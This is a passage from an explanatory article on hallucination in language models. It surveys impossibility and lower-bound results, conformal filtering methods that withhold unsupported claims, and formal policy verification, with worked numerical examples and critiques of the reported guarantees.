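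Generating text without hallucinations is therefore easier than detecting them only because a generator can leave subjects out. A detector must work on any model it is given, and a generator with full breadth must cover every subject, so both face the same obstacle.

A generator can output more than a vanishing share of the truths without outputting all of them. To measure this share, Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Density Measures for Language Generation*, list the truths of K in a fixed order and calculate what share of the first N the generator ever outputs. The lower density is the lowest level to which this share keeps returning as N grows. For any countable collection, they construct a generator that is eventually sound and whose lower density is above a positive constant that does not depend on the collection.

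The best possible constant is 1/2, according to *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026). No generator can guarantee more, because the adversary can use up about half of the truths by showing them first. This limit would hold even if the generator knew K from the start, so requiring eventual soundness does not lower the best possible constant.

This result offers limited reassurance about a real product, because the measure counts everything the generator outputs over an endless run, during which it keeps learning, while a company usually ships a model that has stopped learning. In their 2025 paper, Kleinberg and Wei also study algorithms that choose a whole world to generate from in each round. One such algorithm infinitely often chooses a world that covers essentially all of K. But for some collections, every eventually sound algorithm of this kind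 must also infinitely often choose worlds that cover almost none of K. A company that froze such a system at an arbitrary time might therefore ship one that can generate almost none of K.

A generator with an overall density of 1/2 can also leave large gaps. The 2026 paper uses a stricter measure, the share of truths the generator covers within every sufficiently long stretch of the list. For some countable collections, the best guarantee on this measure is zero, so the adversary can force an eventually sound generator to leave arbitrarily long stretches almost empty. If neighbouring statements concern the same subject, a generator that covers half of all truths could still give a user almost nothing on that subject.

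*Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang, 2026) shows that allowing a generator some hallucinations does not always let it cover more of the truths. The paper lets a generator make infinitely many errors, as long as the long-run share of rounds with errors is at most β. Its Theorem 1.4 describes a collection for which a generator can eventually stop making errors, but only by covering a vanishing share of the truths. For this collection, no generator can guarantee a larger share, even if β is 1, which allows every output to be false.

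For other collections, tolerating errors does help. For every error rate above zero, Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection that a generator can handle at that rate but not at any lower one. These collections are all uncountable, meaning that they contain too many worlds for a numbered list, because countable ones already allow a density of 1/2 without lasting errors. Ordinary facts can produce an uncountable collection. If an endless list of people can have any combination of birthdays, the collection of possible worlds is uncountable, and examples about some people give no information about the rest.

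### Facts that appear only once

Real models learn from a finite amount of text, which raises the question of how often they are wrong after a given amount of training. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, Kalai and Vempala (2023) answer this question for arbitrary facts, which cannot be inferred from other facts. One of their examples is a post about someone eating a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. A model that was not trained on the post cannot infer whether the post is true.

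Their theorem concerns a calibrated model. Here, a model is calibrated if the pieces of information it generates with probability z occur, on average, in a share z of ordinary text. Pretraining, the first stage of training, pushes a model towards calibration because it rewards accurate prediction of text. A model that has had only this stage of training is called a base model.

Suppose half of the lunch posts in the training data report a fact that appears only once. A statistical estimate by Alan Turing and I. J. Good then implies that about half of future posts will report facts missing from the training data. A calibrated model must therefore assign about half of its probability to unseen lunches. But it can't distinguish the true ones from the false ones, which are far more numerous, so nearly all of that probability goes to falsehoods.

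The simplest version of the theorem holds with a probability of at least 99% over the choice of training data:

hallucination rate ≥ M − miscalibration − 300 × (F / H) − 7/√n

M is the share of training items whose fact appears exactly once, and n is the number of training documents. F is the number of facts of this kind, and H is the number of similar false statements. The miscalibration term measures how far the model is from calibrated. Kalai and Vempala also assume that the training documents contain no errors and that all unseen statements are, on average, equally likely to be true.

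If there are a million posts, M is 50%, and there are a million false lunches for every true one, the last two terms are 0.03% and 0.7%. A perfectly calibrated model would then hallucinate in at least 49.3% of the lunch posts it wrote.

The correction terms can be large enough to make the bound useless. For birthdays, each person has one correct date and 364 wrong ones, so the term with F / H is about 82%, and the formula gives a negative number unless M is even larger. *Innovation* (2026) points out a similar problem in a version of the theorem with weaker assumptions, where one error term grows with the number of training documents until the bound is vacuous.

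In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error rate that applies to birthdays and allows for prompts and the answer "I don't know". If 20% of the training examples concern a person whose birthday appears nowhere else in the data, the bound's main term is 20%. For a calibrated model, corrections reduce the bound to about 18% with 100 million training examples and about 8% with one million. They also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is at most slightly above the main term, so no lower bound for all calibrated models could be much higher than that term.

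These theorems explain fewer hallucinations than the papers' titles might suggest. Kalai and Vempala note that most publications probably appear several times in a large corpus, so their theorem does not explain the invented references for which models are notorious. It also does not apply to arithmetic, which follows rules that a model could learn. It does not explain hallucinations in summaries of a supplied document either, because a system that can check its output against the document can filter out the errors.

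### From classifying statements to generating them

Kalai and colleagues derive their bounds from a more general link between generating statements and classifying them. They imagine a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of its items are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the training text, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any base model can serve as a classifier for this test. The classifier marks a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and as invalid otherwise. In the version without prompts, the model's error rate then satisfies

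err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| err_iiv | share of test items that the classifier gets wrong | 10% |
| \|V\|/\|E\| | number of valid statements divided by number of possible errors | 1/364, or 0.3% |
| δ | difference between the total probabilities that the model and the training text give to the statements marked valid | 1% |
| err | probability that the model generates an error | at least 18.7% |

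In the proof, twice err_iiv equals the share of valid text marked invalid plus the share of errors marked valid, because the test is half valid statements and half errors. The model gives each error marked valid a probability above 1/|E|, so the share of errors marked valid is at most the probability that the model generates one of them. The share of valid text marked invalid is the total probability of statements below the threshold in the training text, and the model gives those statements the same total probability, to within δ. Each valid statement below the threshold has a probability of at most 1/|E| under the model, so together they account for at most |V|/|E| of that total. The rest is the probability that the model generates an error below the threshold.

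Kalai and colleagues argue that δ, a weak measure of miscalibration, should be small after pretraining. If δ were large, scaling the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold up or down together would improve the model's predictions, and training would normally have made that improvement already.

The inequality covers more than arbitrary facts, because classifiers fail for many reasons. One is that the model is too simple for the task. Older "trigram" models predict each word from only the previous two, so after "She was completely out of" they cannot use "She" to choose "her mind" over "his mind". If half the prompts begin with "She" and half with "He", any trigram model will be wrong at least half the time.

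Kalai and colleagues conclude that generating valid statements is, in a sense, harder than classifying them. This is compatible with the earlier result that generation is possible where detection is not, because the tasks differ. Their generator has to match the probabilities of the training text to within δ, so it can't produce only a few safe statements. Their classification problem also includes labelled errors, which a detector in the first version of the game isn't given.

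### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, argue that every language model must hallucinate, however good its design and training data. They define a model as any computer program that always returns an output, and the truth as a function that gives exactly one correct output for each prompt.

Their proof uses Georg Cantor's diagonalization method. Suppose somebody numbers all the prompts and all the models in a family, counting each stage of training as a separate model. Xu and colleagues define the correct output for the first prompt as something other than the first model's output, for the second prompt as something other than the second model's, and so on. Every model is then wrong on at least one prompt. If the correct output for each prompt instead differs from the outputs of all the models up to and including the one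 with the same number, each model is wrong on every prompt from its own number onwards.

The proof shows that for every model there is some possible ground truth, f, on which it fails. Xu and colleagues also conclude that real models must hallucinate, because their formal world is part of the real one. That step seems weak, because they construct f specifically to disagree with the models and don't show that the facts users ask about behave like f. Abstaining doesn't help in their setting, because "I don't know" is wrong unless it is the one correct output.

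Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, accept the mathematics but dispute its practical importance. They strengthen the result by showing that a single assignment of acceptable answers can make every computable model fail on infinitely many prompts. But an infinite set of prompts can have a tiny probability. For example, if prompt number i occurs with probability (1/2)^i, the infinitely many prompts after the tenth have a combined probability of less than one in a thousand.

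They then prove that, given enough correct training data, the probability of hallucination can be as small as anyone likes, whatever the truth is and however users' prompts are distributed. The proof uses a program that memorizes question-and-answer pairs and returns the memorized answer if it has one and an empty string if not. The training data must include nearly all the prompts users are likely to type, up to a length they rarely exceed.

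With an alphabet of 27 symbols, there are more than 10^28 possible prompts of 20 characters, and covering them under this proof would take more training pairs than that. Suzuki and colleagues acknowledge the problem and show that no method could work with much less data without assumptions about language. They aim only to show that diagonalization cannot be what causes hallucinations in practice, for which the size of the data set doesn't matter.

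In the terms used here, the memorizing program never hallucinates, because every non-empty answer it gives comes from correct training data. The quantity that shrinks towards zero is the share of prompts it leaves unanswered. That share is closely related to the probability that the next fact is missing from the training data, which is the quantity in Kalai and Vempala's theorem. A calibrated base model guesses at missing facts instead of leaving the answer empty as the memorizing program does.

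Kalai and colleagues likewise argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A system with a database of answers, a calculator and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate, like the earlier program that answers only from a table of capital cities. But it would not be calibrated, because ordinary text doesn't consist mostly of "I don't know". Later training can also reduce hallucinations but make the model less calibrated.

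Abstaining can be the best policy. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) analyses learners under a scoring rule that makes an answer worthwhile only if its chance of being right exceeds a threshold t. For any t of at least 50%, a learner that never answers wrongly gets the best possible worst-case score. When t is 90%, a learner that always answers falls five times as far short of a perfect score as one that never answers wrongly.

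These positions are therefore compatible. Xu and colleagues count the prompts on which a model fails, require an answer to each, and let the correct answers depend on the model. Suzuki and colleagues weight each failure by how often users type that prompt. Kalai and colleagues accept "I don't know" as a valid answer, and their lower bound applies only to models that closely imitate the training text. Someone who promises a sound product can accept all three results, as long as the product may abstain.

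Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, models the parts of a language model as bidders who compete to shape its answer. The paper's theorem is that when these parts contest the same fact, no way of combining them can satisfy four conditions at once, including truthful reporting and adding no confidence beyond what the parts supplied. Karpowicz defines hallucination as excess confidence, so even a correct answer can count as a hallucination. Karpowicz also states that the theorem does not prove that any output must be false.

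In some formal subjects, no amount of training data lets a program that always stops avoid both wrong answers and needless abstentions. Imamura (2026), in *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability*, considers a program that answers "yes", "no" or "abstain" to questions about a formal theory such as arithmetic. The correct answer is "yes" if the theory proves the statement and "no" if it refutes it. Classical results in logic imply that no program can always stop and also answer correctly whenever the theory proves or refutes the statement. A sound program that always stops must therefore abstain on infinitely many statements that the theory settles, just as a filter must make infinitely many errors under an undecidable policy.

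This limit doesn't apply to decidable theories, such as arithmetic without multiplication. It also doesn't apply if the program may run forever, because the program can then search through all possible proofs and answer when it finds a proof or a refutation. But a user who is still waiting cannot know whether an answer will ever come.

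## Guaranteeing a low error rate by withholding claims

A program that abstains whenever it lacks a verified answer never hallucinates, but most products have no table of verified answers. They can usually compute a score for how trustworthy each claim looks and withhold the claims that score low. Nobody knows in advance how high a false claim will score, so the right cut-off isn't obvious. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that sets the cut-off from labelled examples and guarantees an error rate, however good the scores are. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, adapted it to free-text answers and called the result conformal factuality.

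### Setting the threshold

The procedure needs a calibration set of n prompts and the system's responses to them, in which someone has labelled every claim as supported or unsupported. The user also chooses α, the largest share of responses that may contain an unsupported claim.

1. Split each calibration response into claims.
2. Give each claim a score, with higher scores for more trustworthy claims.
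3. For each response, write down the score of its highest-scoring unsupported claim, or minus infinity if it has none.
4. Sort these n values from lowest to highest. The threshold is the value in position ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. If that position is greater than n, the threshold is infinite.
5. For a new prompt, split and score the response in the same way, and release only the claims that score above the threshold.

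Mohri and Hashimoto used GPT-4 to split the responses into claims. Their best scoring method sampled five more responses to the same prompt and counted how many contained the claim. GPT-4 then merged the remaining claims into fluent text. The guarantee holds for any scoring method, even one that assigns random numbers, but a bad method raises the threshold so high that few claims remain.

Suppose there are nine calibration responses and α is 20%. The values from step 3 are 0.12, 0.20, 0.31, 0.35, 0.44, 0.52, 0.61, 0.73 and 0.90. The position is ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the threshold is the eighth value, 0.73. A new response about Marie Curie contains four claims.

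| Claim | Score | Supported | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| She won two Nobel Prizes | 0.96 | yes | released |
| She was born in Warsaw | 0.85 | yes | released |
| She discovered polonium | 0.70 | yes | withheld |
| She was born in 1869 | 0.41 | no | withheld |

The filter withholds the false birth year, but also a true claim about polonium. The new response has a value too, 0.41, though nobody has labelled its claims yet. If the new prompt comes from the same source as the calibration prompts, this value is equally likely to fall in any of the ten places when the ten values are ranked. In eight of those places it is no higher than the threshold, and the filter then withholds every unsupported claim. This guarantees at least an 80% chance that the filtered response contains no unsupported claims.

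The position in step 4 is at most n only if n ≥ 1/α − 1. For a 95% target, this means at least 19 calibration responses. With 18, the position is ⌈19 × 0.95⌉ = 19, but there is no nineteenth value, so the threshold is infinite and the system withholds everything. A 99% target needs at least 99 responses. A system that only just meets these minimums is fragile. With exactly 19 responses for a 95% target, the threshold is the highest of the 19 values, so one unsupported claim, or one mislabeled supported claim, determines how much the system withholds from every future user.

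### What the guarantee covers

The exact guarantee assumes that the n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Random draws from a single pool satisfy this. Under this assumption, the probability that every released claim in the new response is supported is at least 1 − α. If no two of the values are equal, this probability is also at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1), so it is close to the target when the calibration set is large.

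The error rate is measured per response, so one unsupported claim among twenty makes the whole response a failure. Mohri and Hashimoto also give a weaker version, in which a chosen fraction of the released claims must be supported, but they found that it gained little. The standard for "supported" is set by the person or model that labelled the calibration set, including any labelling mistakes. The guarantee covers the list of released claims, and it extends to the merged text only if the merging step adds nothing, which they assume.

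The probability is an average over prompts, so the system may still fail often on some group of prompts. It is also an average over the calibration sets that a company might draw. With 19 responses, the chance that all 19 values fall below the level needed to protect 90% of responses is 0.9^19, or 13.5%. So about one in seven companies that followed the procedure correctly would have a true rate below 90%. With 299 responses, the true rate varies much less, with a standard deviation of about 1.3 percentage points.

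In the original experiments, Mohri and Hashimoto hand-labelled GPT-4's responses to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. For biographies, they could raise the share of fully supported responses from about 25% to about 80% while keeping around half of the claims. For Natural Questions, a set of real Google search queries, raising the share by about 15 points required removing a quarter of the claims. For mathematics problems, the same gain required removing about a tenth. The results closely matched the targets on average over 1,000 random splits of the data, but results for individual splits varied with a standard deviation of about 9 points, partly because each split had only 25 test responses.

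### Controlling other kinds of error

Conformal factuality treats a response with one unsupported claim like a response with ten. Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos and colleagues developed, works with any loss between 0 and 1, such as the share of fields that a model gets wrong when it fills in a form. It chooses the lowest threshold at which

(sum of the n calibration losses + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

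The extra 1 stands for the new case, whose loss is unknown and might be the maximum. If the loss is 1 whenever the system releases an unsupported claim and 0 otherwise, this rule gives the same threshold as conformal factuality and the same minimum of 19 calibration responses for a 95% target. Even with no failures, 18 responses give 1/19, or 5.3%, while 19 give exactly 5%.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the proof requires that raising the threshold never raises the loss. The share of released claims that are unsupported, which is the figure in a promise like "less than 1% of our claims are false", breaks this condition. Suppose a response has two claims, an unsupported one that scores 0.9 and a supported one that scores 0.6. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 withholds the supported claim, so the unsupported share of released claims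 rises from half to all.

Prinster and colleagues handle such losses by starting from the strictest threshold and lowering it only while the average calibration loss stays within the target. Their guarantee instead assumes that the loss changes smoothly with the threshold and that replacing one calibration case does not change the result much.

### The least that a filter must withhold

However well a filter works, the base rate of errors limits how many inputs it can answer. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, derives the limit in a few lines. Let μ be the error rate when the system answers everything, α the tolerated error rate among the answers it gives, and p the answer rate. Errors on answered inputs then make up at most αp of all inputs. Errors on unanswered inputs make up at most 1 − p, because there are no more unanswered inputs than that. Together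 they must account for all the errors, so

μ ≤ αp + (1 − p)

and rearranging this gives

share unanswered ≥ (μ − α) / (1 − α)

With μ = 30% and α = 5%, at least 0.25/0.95, or about 26%, of inputs go unanswered. Suppose 300 of 1,000 responses are wrong and a perfect filter withholds only wrong ones. After it withholds 264, 36 of the remaining 736 responses are wrong, which is just under 5%.

This limit applies to filters that release or withhold a whole response. A filter that deletes single claims can release a response after removing its one unsupported claim, so it may keep a higher answer rate. The formula then applies to claims instead of responses. If 30% of claims are unsupported and the target is for at most 5% of released claims to be unsupported, the filter must withhold at least 26% of claims.

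Real filters withhold more than the minimum because their scores don't perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. If the scores carry no information about correctness, the error rate among the released answers stays at 30% whatever the threshold, and the filter can meet the target only by releasing nothing.

Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and target error rate, with targets from 5% to 20%. The tasks included extracting names, answering questions and filling in structured records. The best of three versions of risk control could certify a threshold with 90% confidence in only 80 combinations (11%). All 80 met their targets on test data. For one set of questions, the average base error rate was 80%, so meeting a 10% target would have required leaving at least 78% of the questions unanswered. Anyone who has measured the base error rate can calculate this minimum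 before collecting a calibration set.

### When empty answers count as correct

Conformal factuality counts an empty answer as fully supported, because it contains no unsupported claim. In the example with 300 wrong responses in 1,000, withholding 250 of the wrong ones would meet a 95% target, although 50 of the 750 remaining answers, or 6.7%, would be wrong. A filter that released only 100 responses, half of them containing an unsupported claim, would meet the same target, because 950 of the 1,000 would still count as successes.

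Rehman and Yeh (2026) report enough detail in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* to show how much this matters in practice. They tested systems that search Wikipedia up to three times before answering, built on the models GPT-6 Luna and Llama 3.1 8B. For each model and each of three datasets, they collected responses to 60 questions. They randomly split these into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing, and repeated the split 100 times. The table below shows the results for GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions. Its last two columns can be calculated from the two before them.

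| Target | Questions that keep an answer | Fully supported among those answers | Questions with a fully supported answer | Success rate if empty answers count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no filter | 100% | 65.33% | 65.3% | 65.3% |
| 80% | 79.27% | 78.06% | 61.9% | 82.6% |
| 90% | 51.37% | 84.53% | 43.4% | 92.1% |
| 95% | 17.23% | 89.14% | 15.4% | 98.1% |

At the 95% target, 82.77% of the questions get an empty answer, and another 15.36% (17.23% × 89.14%) get an answer that is fully supported. The conformal guarantee applies to the sum of these two, which is a success rate of about 98%. Of the non-empty answers, about one in nine contains an unsupported claim.

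The filter reduces the share of questions that get an answer with an unsupported claim from 34.7% to 1.9%, but it also reduces the share that get a fully supported answer from 65.3% to 15.4%. Most of this loss comes from the score rather than the minimum that Kotte derived. A perfect filter for whole responses could have reached the same 89.14% rate of fully supported answers by withholding about 27% of answers, while this one withheld about 83%. The score multiplies the similarity between the search query and a passage by the similarity between the passage and the claim, so a false claim about the right subject can score as high as a true one.

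More questions kept an answer in other tests. With Llama on TriviaQA, 60.17% did at the 95% target, and 94.56% of those answers were fully supported. All these figures are rough, because the 100 splits reuse the same 60 responses and an answer rate of 17% leaves only about five answers in each test half. Each model also labelled its own claims, so the labels may repeat its mistakes.

One remedy is to report the answer rate as well. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-Based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) recommend reporting both this rate and the success rate among non-empty answers for systems that answer from supplied documents. They also check whether the remaining text contains enough to answer the question, since a filter can keep several true sentences but delete the one the user needed.

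Another remedy is to guarantee correctness among the answers the system gives. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attempts this for whole answers. Suppose a model would be right on 60% of questions, and a filter releases answers to half of all questions while keeping 75% of the correct answers. Then 0.75 × 0.6 / 0.5, or 90%, of the released answers are correct. The paper's bound has this form, but it treats the accuracy on the calibration questions as the model's true accuracy. If the calibration questions happened to be easy and the true accuracy were 50%, only 75% of the released answers would be correct. Kotte's versions of risk control allow for this sampling error, which is partly why they can certify so few systems.

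### When the data change

Exchangeability can fail without anyone noticing. If customers start asking about a new product, or a supplier updates the model, the scores of false claims may no longer follow the pattern in the calibration set. The guarantee then no longer applies, even though the threshold hasn't changed.

Chen and colleagues tested this by filtering the output of small open models with thresholds calibrated on the GPT-4 responses that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled. The share of responses with only true claims sometimes fell below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was large on mathematics problems. With one model, some scores based on entailment (whether the reference text implies the claim) still met the targets, but the filtering removed many true claims. The same scores behaved differently with a different model.

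A second test replaced some of the true claims in the responses with plausible false ones written by a model. It used only false claims that the model classified as ones it might have produced itself. As the share of these false claims rose from 10% to 50%, the share of responses with only true claims fell sharply below the target.

One defence is to put distractors into the calibration set too. When 25% of the test claims were distractors, calibrating with only 10% still left the success rate far below the target. Calibrating with 25% or more brought it back up but left many more answers empty. A company would have to guess the rate of such errors in advance, and a cautious guess would leave more answers empty even if the errors never occur.

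Kotte set a threshold on one dataset and used it on another, aiming for at most 10% errors among the answers given. The system missed this target on 14 of 16 such transfers, and on the other two it abstained almost completely. The test was severe because base error rates on the new data ranged from 40% to 84%, so even a perfect filter would have had to leave at least a third of inputs unanswered. Two of the three pairs of datasets involved extracting names from text, and the third involved answering questions. The system also failed under smaller changes, missing its target in 15 of 25 configurations when Kotte split datasets by publication date or source document instead of at random.

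A threshold can also adapt during use as feedback on released answers arrives. Kotte tried one such method with seven settings, and each missed the target on 14 of the 16 transfers. That result is weak evidence against adaptive thresholds in general, because the update rule as printed lowers the threshold after errors, which would release more answers instead of fewer.

Kotte's theoretical argument is stronger. A system that gets feedback only on the answers it releases has no information about new data before its first release, and the new data may be much worse than the old. Such a system therefore cannot guarantee its error rate under arbitrary changes in the data if it ever releases an answer. A monitor that also received the correct verdict on withheld answers never exceeded the target error rate on the 16 transfers. On other data where the target was achievable, it released 65% to 97%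 of answers. This protection requires someone to keep checking the withheld answers.

### Guarantees for each kind of prompt

Changed data can break a guarantee partly because the guarantee averages over all prompts. If a system meets its target separately on billing questions and on technical questions, a change in the mix of the two cannot break the guarantee. A guarantee for every individual prompt would be better, but *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* (Ye, Pan and Li, 2026) notes that earlier work proved this impossible without further assumptions. Researchers therefore aim for guarantees that hold for groups of prompts, or for features such as length and topic.

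The simplest method is to calibrate each group separately. The same proof then applies within each group, and each group needs the same minimum number of labelled responses as before. For a 95% target, that minimum is 19, so ten groups need at least 190 responses. The system must also be able to identify which group a new prompt belongs to.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) proposed fitting a threshold that varies with features of the prompt and response, so that the guarantee holds across groups the user defines beforehand. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that needs no predefined groups. It uses a numerical representation of the prompt to predict how strict the threshold has to be, divides the claims' scores by that prediction, and then calibrates a single threshold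 for the rescaled scores.

They compared the methods on 300 responses for each of eight topics, with a target of 80%. For Gemma-3 12B, the shares of fully supported responses on four of the topics were as follows.

| Topic | One threshold for all | Prompt-adaptive | Separate threshold per topic | Cherian, Gibbs and Candès |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artworks | 65.1% | 81.2% | 80.0% | 81.8% |
| Events | 74.0% | 77.7% | 79.4% | 82.8% |
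| Landmarks | 79.8% | 79.3% | 80.5% | 82.2% |
| Movies | 87.7% | 80.0% | 80.2% | 81.2% |

With a single threshold, the system met its target on average, but more than a third of the responses about artworks contained an unsupported claim. All three alternatives brought every topic close to 80%. The prompt-adaptive method did so without knowing the topic, but its formal guarantee holds only on average over all prompts. The table is evidence that the method works for these topics, and a user with different topics would have to test it again.

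Evening out the error rate did not reduce the overall loss of claims. For this model, both the single threshold and the prompt-adaptive one removed roughly 80% to 90% of the claims on each topic, including about 81% of the correct claims. The adaptive method mostly shifted the losses between topics, removing more claims about artworks and fewer about inventions.

Group guarantees also fail when the prompts within a group change. In *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026) calibrated a method with group guarantees on easy medical questions and tested it on harder ones. The target was for 80% of responses to be fully supported, but the share in the three risk groups fell to between 65% and 77%. They then resampled the calibration set to resemble the test questions, which needs no new labels. This raised the shares to between 75% and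 84%, but two of the three groups still missed the target.

### Keeping more of the answer

The threshold in conformal factuality depends on the highest-scoring unsupported claim in each calibration response, so a few false claims with very high scores can make it extremely strict. Noh and colleagues replace this single score with a running product. They sort the claims by their estimated probability of being true and multiply the probabilities in order, stopping before the product falls below a calibrated threshold. If the probabilities are 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.70, the running products are 0.99, 0.97, 0.92 and 0.65, so a threshold of 0.9 keeps the first three claims. They also combine estimates from three language models, because different models miss different false claims.

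On long answers to medical questions, this kept far more text than the older methods at the same targets.

| Target | Mohri and Hashimoto | Cherian, Gibbs and Candès | Noh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6% of claims kept | 56% | 71% |
| 90% | 2% | 31% | 50% |
| 95% | 1% | 18% | 30% |

Even the best method here deletes 70% of the claims at a 95% target. On biographies it kept only 13%.

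Cherian, Gibbs and Candès also offer a way to keep more claims by letting the tolerated error rate vary from one response to the next. Noh and colleagues object that this is unsuitable for high-stakes uses, which need a fixed rate. When they set the varying-rate method to keep about as much of the biographies as their own method kept at a 90% target, only 72% of its responses were fully supported. A vendor who lets the error rate vary would need to show each user the rate that applies to their answer.

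Results for the original method differ so much between papers that readers should treat all such comparisons with caution. At an 80% target on biographies, Mohri and Hashimoto kept about half of the claims, Rubashevskii and colleagues kept about a fifth, and Noh and colleagues kept 2%. All three used the same rule for the threshold, so the difference must come from the responses, the scores and the labels. A buyer therefore can't tell from a method's name how much text it will keep, and has to measure this on their own prompts.

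Deleting claims can also damage what remains, because a proof with a missing step may be useless even if every other step is right. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues, 2026) avoids deletion by choosing among whole responses. The system samples 20 responses to a prompt and multiplies the scores of the claims in each. It then picks at random among the responses whose product passes a calibrated threshold. "I don't know" is always one of the options, so the system can abstain when every response fails. The guarantee again counts abstentions as correct.

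On mathematics problems, the older filter left many solutions incomplete at targets of 60% and above. The solutions released by the new method were complete more often, and the share that were complete rose with the target. On biographies, a language model acting as judge rated the released responses as more complete and helpful than the filtered ones at high targets. But slightly fewer of the released responses were free of false claims, because the new method cannot delete one false sentence from an otherwise accurate biography. When the judge also rated refusals, the filtered biographies scored higher on average, because it rated a shortened biography higher than a refusal.

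## Guaranteeing correctness by checking against formal rules

Filters that rely on scores can guarantee only that errors will be rare on average. A stronger guarantee is possible when the reference is a set of rules in a formal language, which has a fixed grammar and gives every expression one exact meaning. A program can then prove that a claim follows from the rules, and a system that releases only proven claims is sound as long as the program has no bugs. But people write policies, questions and answers in ordinary language, so a person or a model has to translate them first. If the translation is wrong, the program can produce a valid proof of a false claim.

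### From a policy to a verdict

Amazon sells a service of this kind, called Automated Reasoning checks, which compares a chatbot's answers with a company's policy. An, Bayless and colleagues, in *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, explain it with a park that has these admission rules:

- Entry costs $50, or 75% of that in the low season.
- Seniors get 40% off, but anyone who gets a discount pays a $10 processing fee.
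- Visitors can pay up to half of the final admission with credits. A credit is worth $1 and costs $0.60, and the park sells them in batches of five. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%.
- A 10% tax applies to the final expense.

A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough for a visit in the low season, and the chatbot says no. The obvious calculation supports this answer. The low-season price is $37.50, the discount reduces it to $22.50, the fee raises it to $32.50, and tax raises it to $35.75. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1 both reasoned this way and approved the chatbot's answer.

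They were wrong, because credits make the visit affordable. Admission is $38.13 with the 25% discount and the fee. The senior covers $15 of that with credits that cost $9 and pays the remaining $23.13 in cash. The total is $32.13, or $35.34 with tax, which is six cents under the budget.

The service can find this case because it searches for exceptions. Before anyone asks a question, a language model translates the policy into variables and rules, such as "if it is the low season, the admission fee is 0.75 times the base fee". When an answer arrives, three language models each translate the question and answer into premises and a conclusion. Here the premises are that the visitor is a senior, it is the low season and the budget is $35.40. The conclusion is that the visitor can't enter. A program compares the logical meaning of the translations, and by default the check continues only if all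 three agree.

An SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and numerical conditions, then looks for a case where the rules and premises hold but the conclusion is false. If it proves no such case exists, the conclusion follows from the policy. No solver can settle every question in this language, because the rules may multiply whole-number variables together. In the park example, the solver finds such a case, the purchase of 15 credits. It also finds that the chatbot is right when the visitor buys no credits, so the verdict is "satisfiable".

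| Verdict | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Valid | the rules and premises imply the conclusion |
| Invalid | the rules and premises imply that the conclusion is false |
| Satisfiable | the conclusion is true in some permitted cases and false in others |
| Impossible | the premises contradict the rules |
| Translation ambiguous | too few of the translations agree |
| No translations | the policy's variables cannot express the text |
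| Too complex | the text or its translation is too long |

Only "valid" counts as approval. The service checks for "impossible" first, because contradictory premises imply every conclusion and the solver could otherwise prove anything.

The verdict still depends on how the models interpret the policy. In this example, "final expense" means the $32.13 the visitor spends. If the tax applied to the full $38.13 instead, the same purchase would cost $35.94 and exceed the budget. The solver can't determine which interpretation the park intended.

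### What 99% soundness means

An and colleagues tested the service on 563 answers, 377 of them valid, to questions about 59 documents. They made most of the other 186 by removing or contradicting conditions in correct answers, so these errors may not resemble the mistakes chatbots make. They had the service check each answer three times, for 1,689 decisions, and nobody corrected the translated policies beforehand.

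| | Service approves | Service does not approve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is valid | 169 | 962 | 1,131 |
| Answer is not valid | 10 | 548 | 558 |
| Total | 179 | 1,510 | 1,689 |

Amazon defines soundness as 1 minus the share of all decisions that are false approvals, which gives 1 − 10/1,689, or 99.4%. The same counts give a precision of 94.4% (169 of 179), so about one approved answer in 18 was wrong. The service approved 10 of the 558 answers that weren't valid, so as a hallucination detector it missed 1.8% of hallucinations. Its recall was 14.9% (169 of 1,131), so it raised false alarms on the other 85.1% of valid answers.

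Under this definition, a guard that approves nothing scores 100%, and one that approves everything scores 67.0%, because 558 of the 1,689 answers are wrong. A guard that approved 179 answers at random would wrongly approve about 59 and score 96.5%. The lowest possible score rises with the chatbot's accuracy. If only 1% of the chatbot's answers were wrong, a guard that approved everything would meet Amazon's target of 99%.

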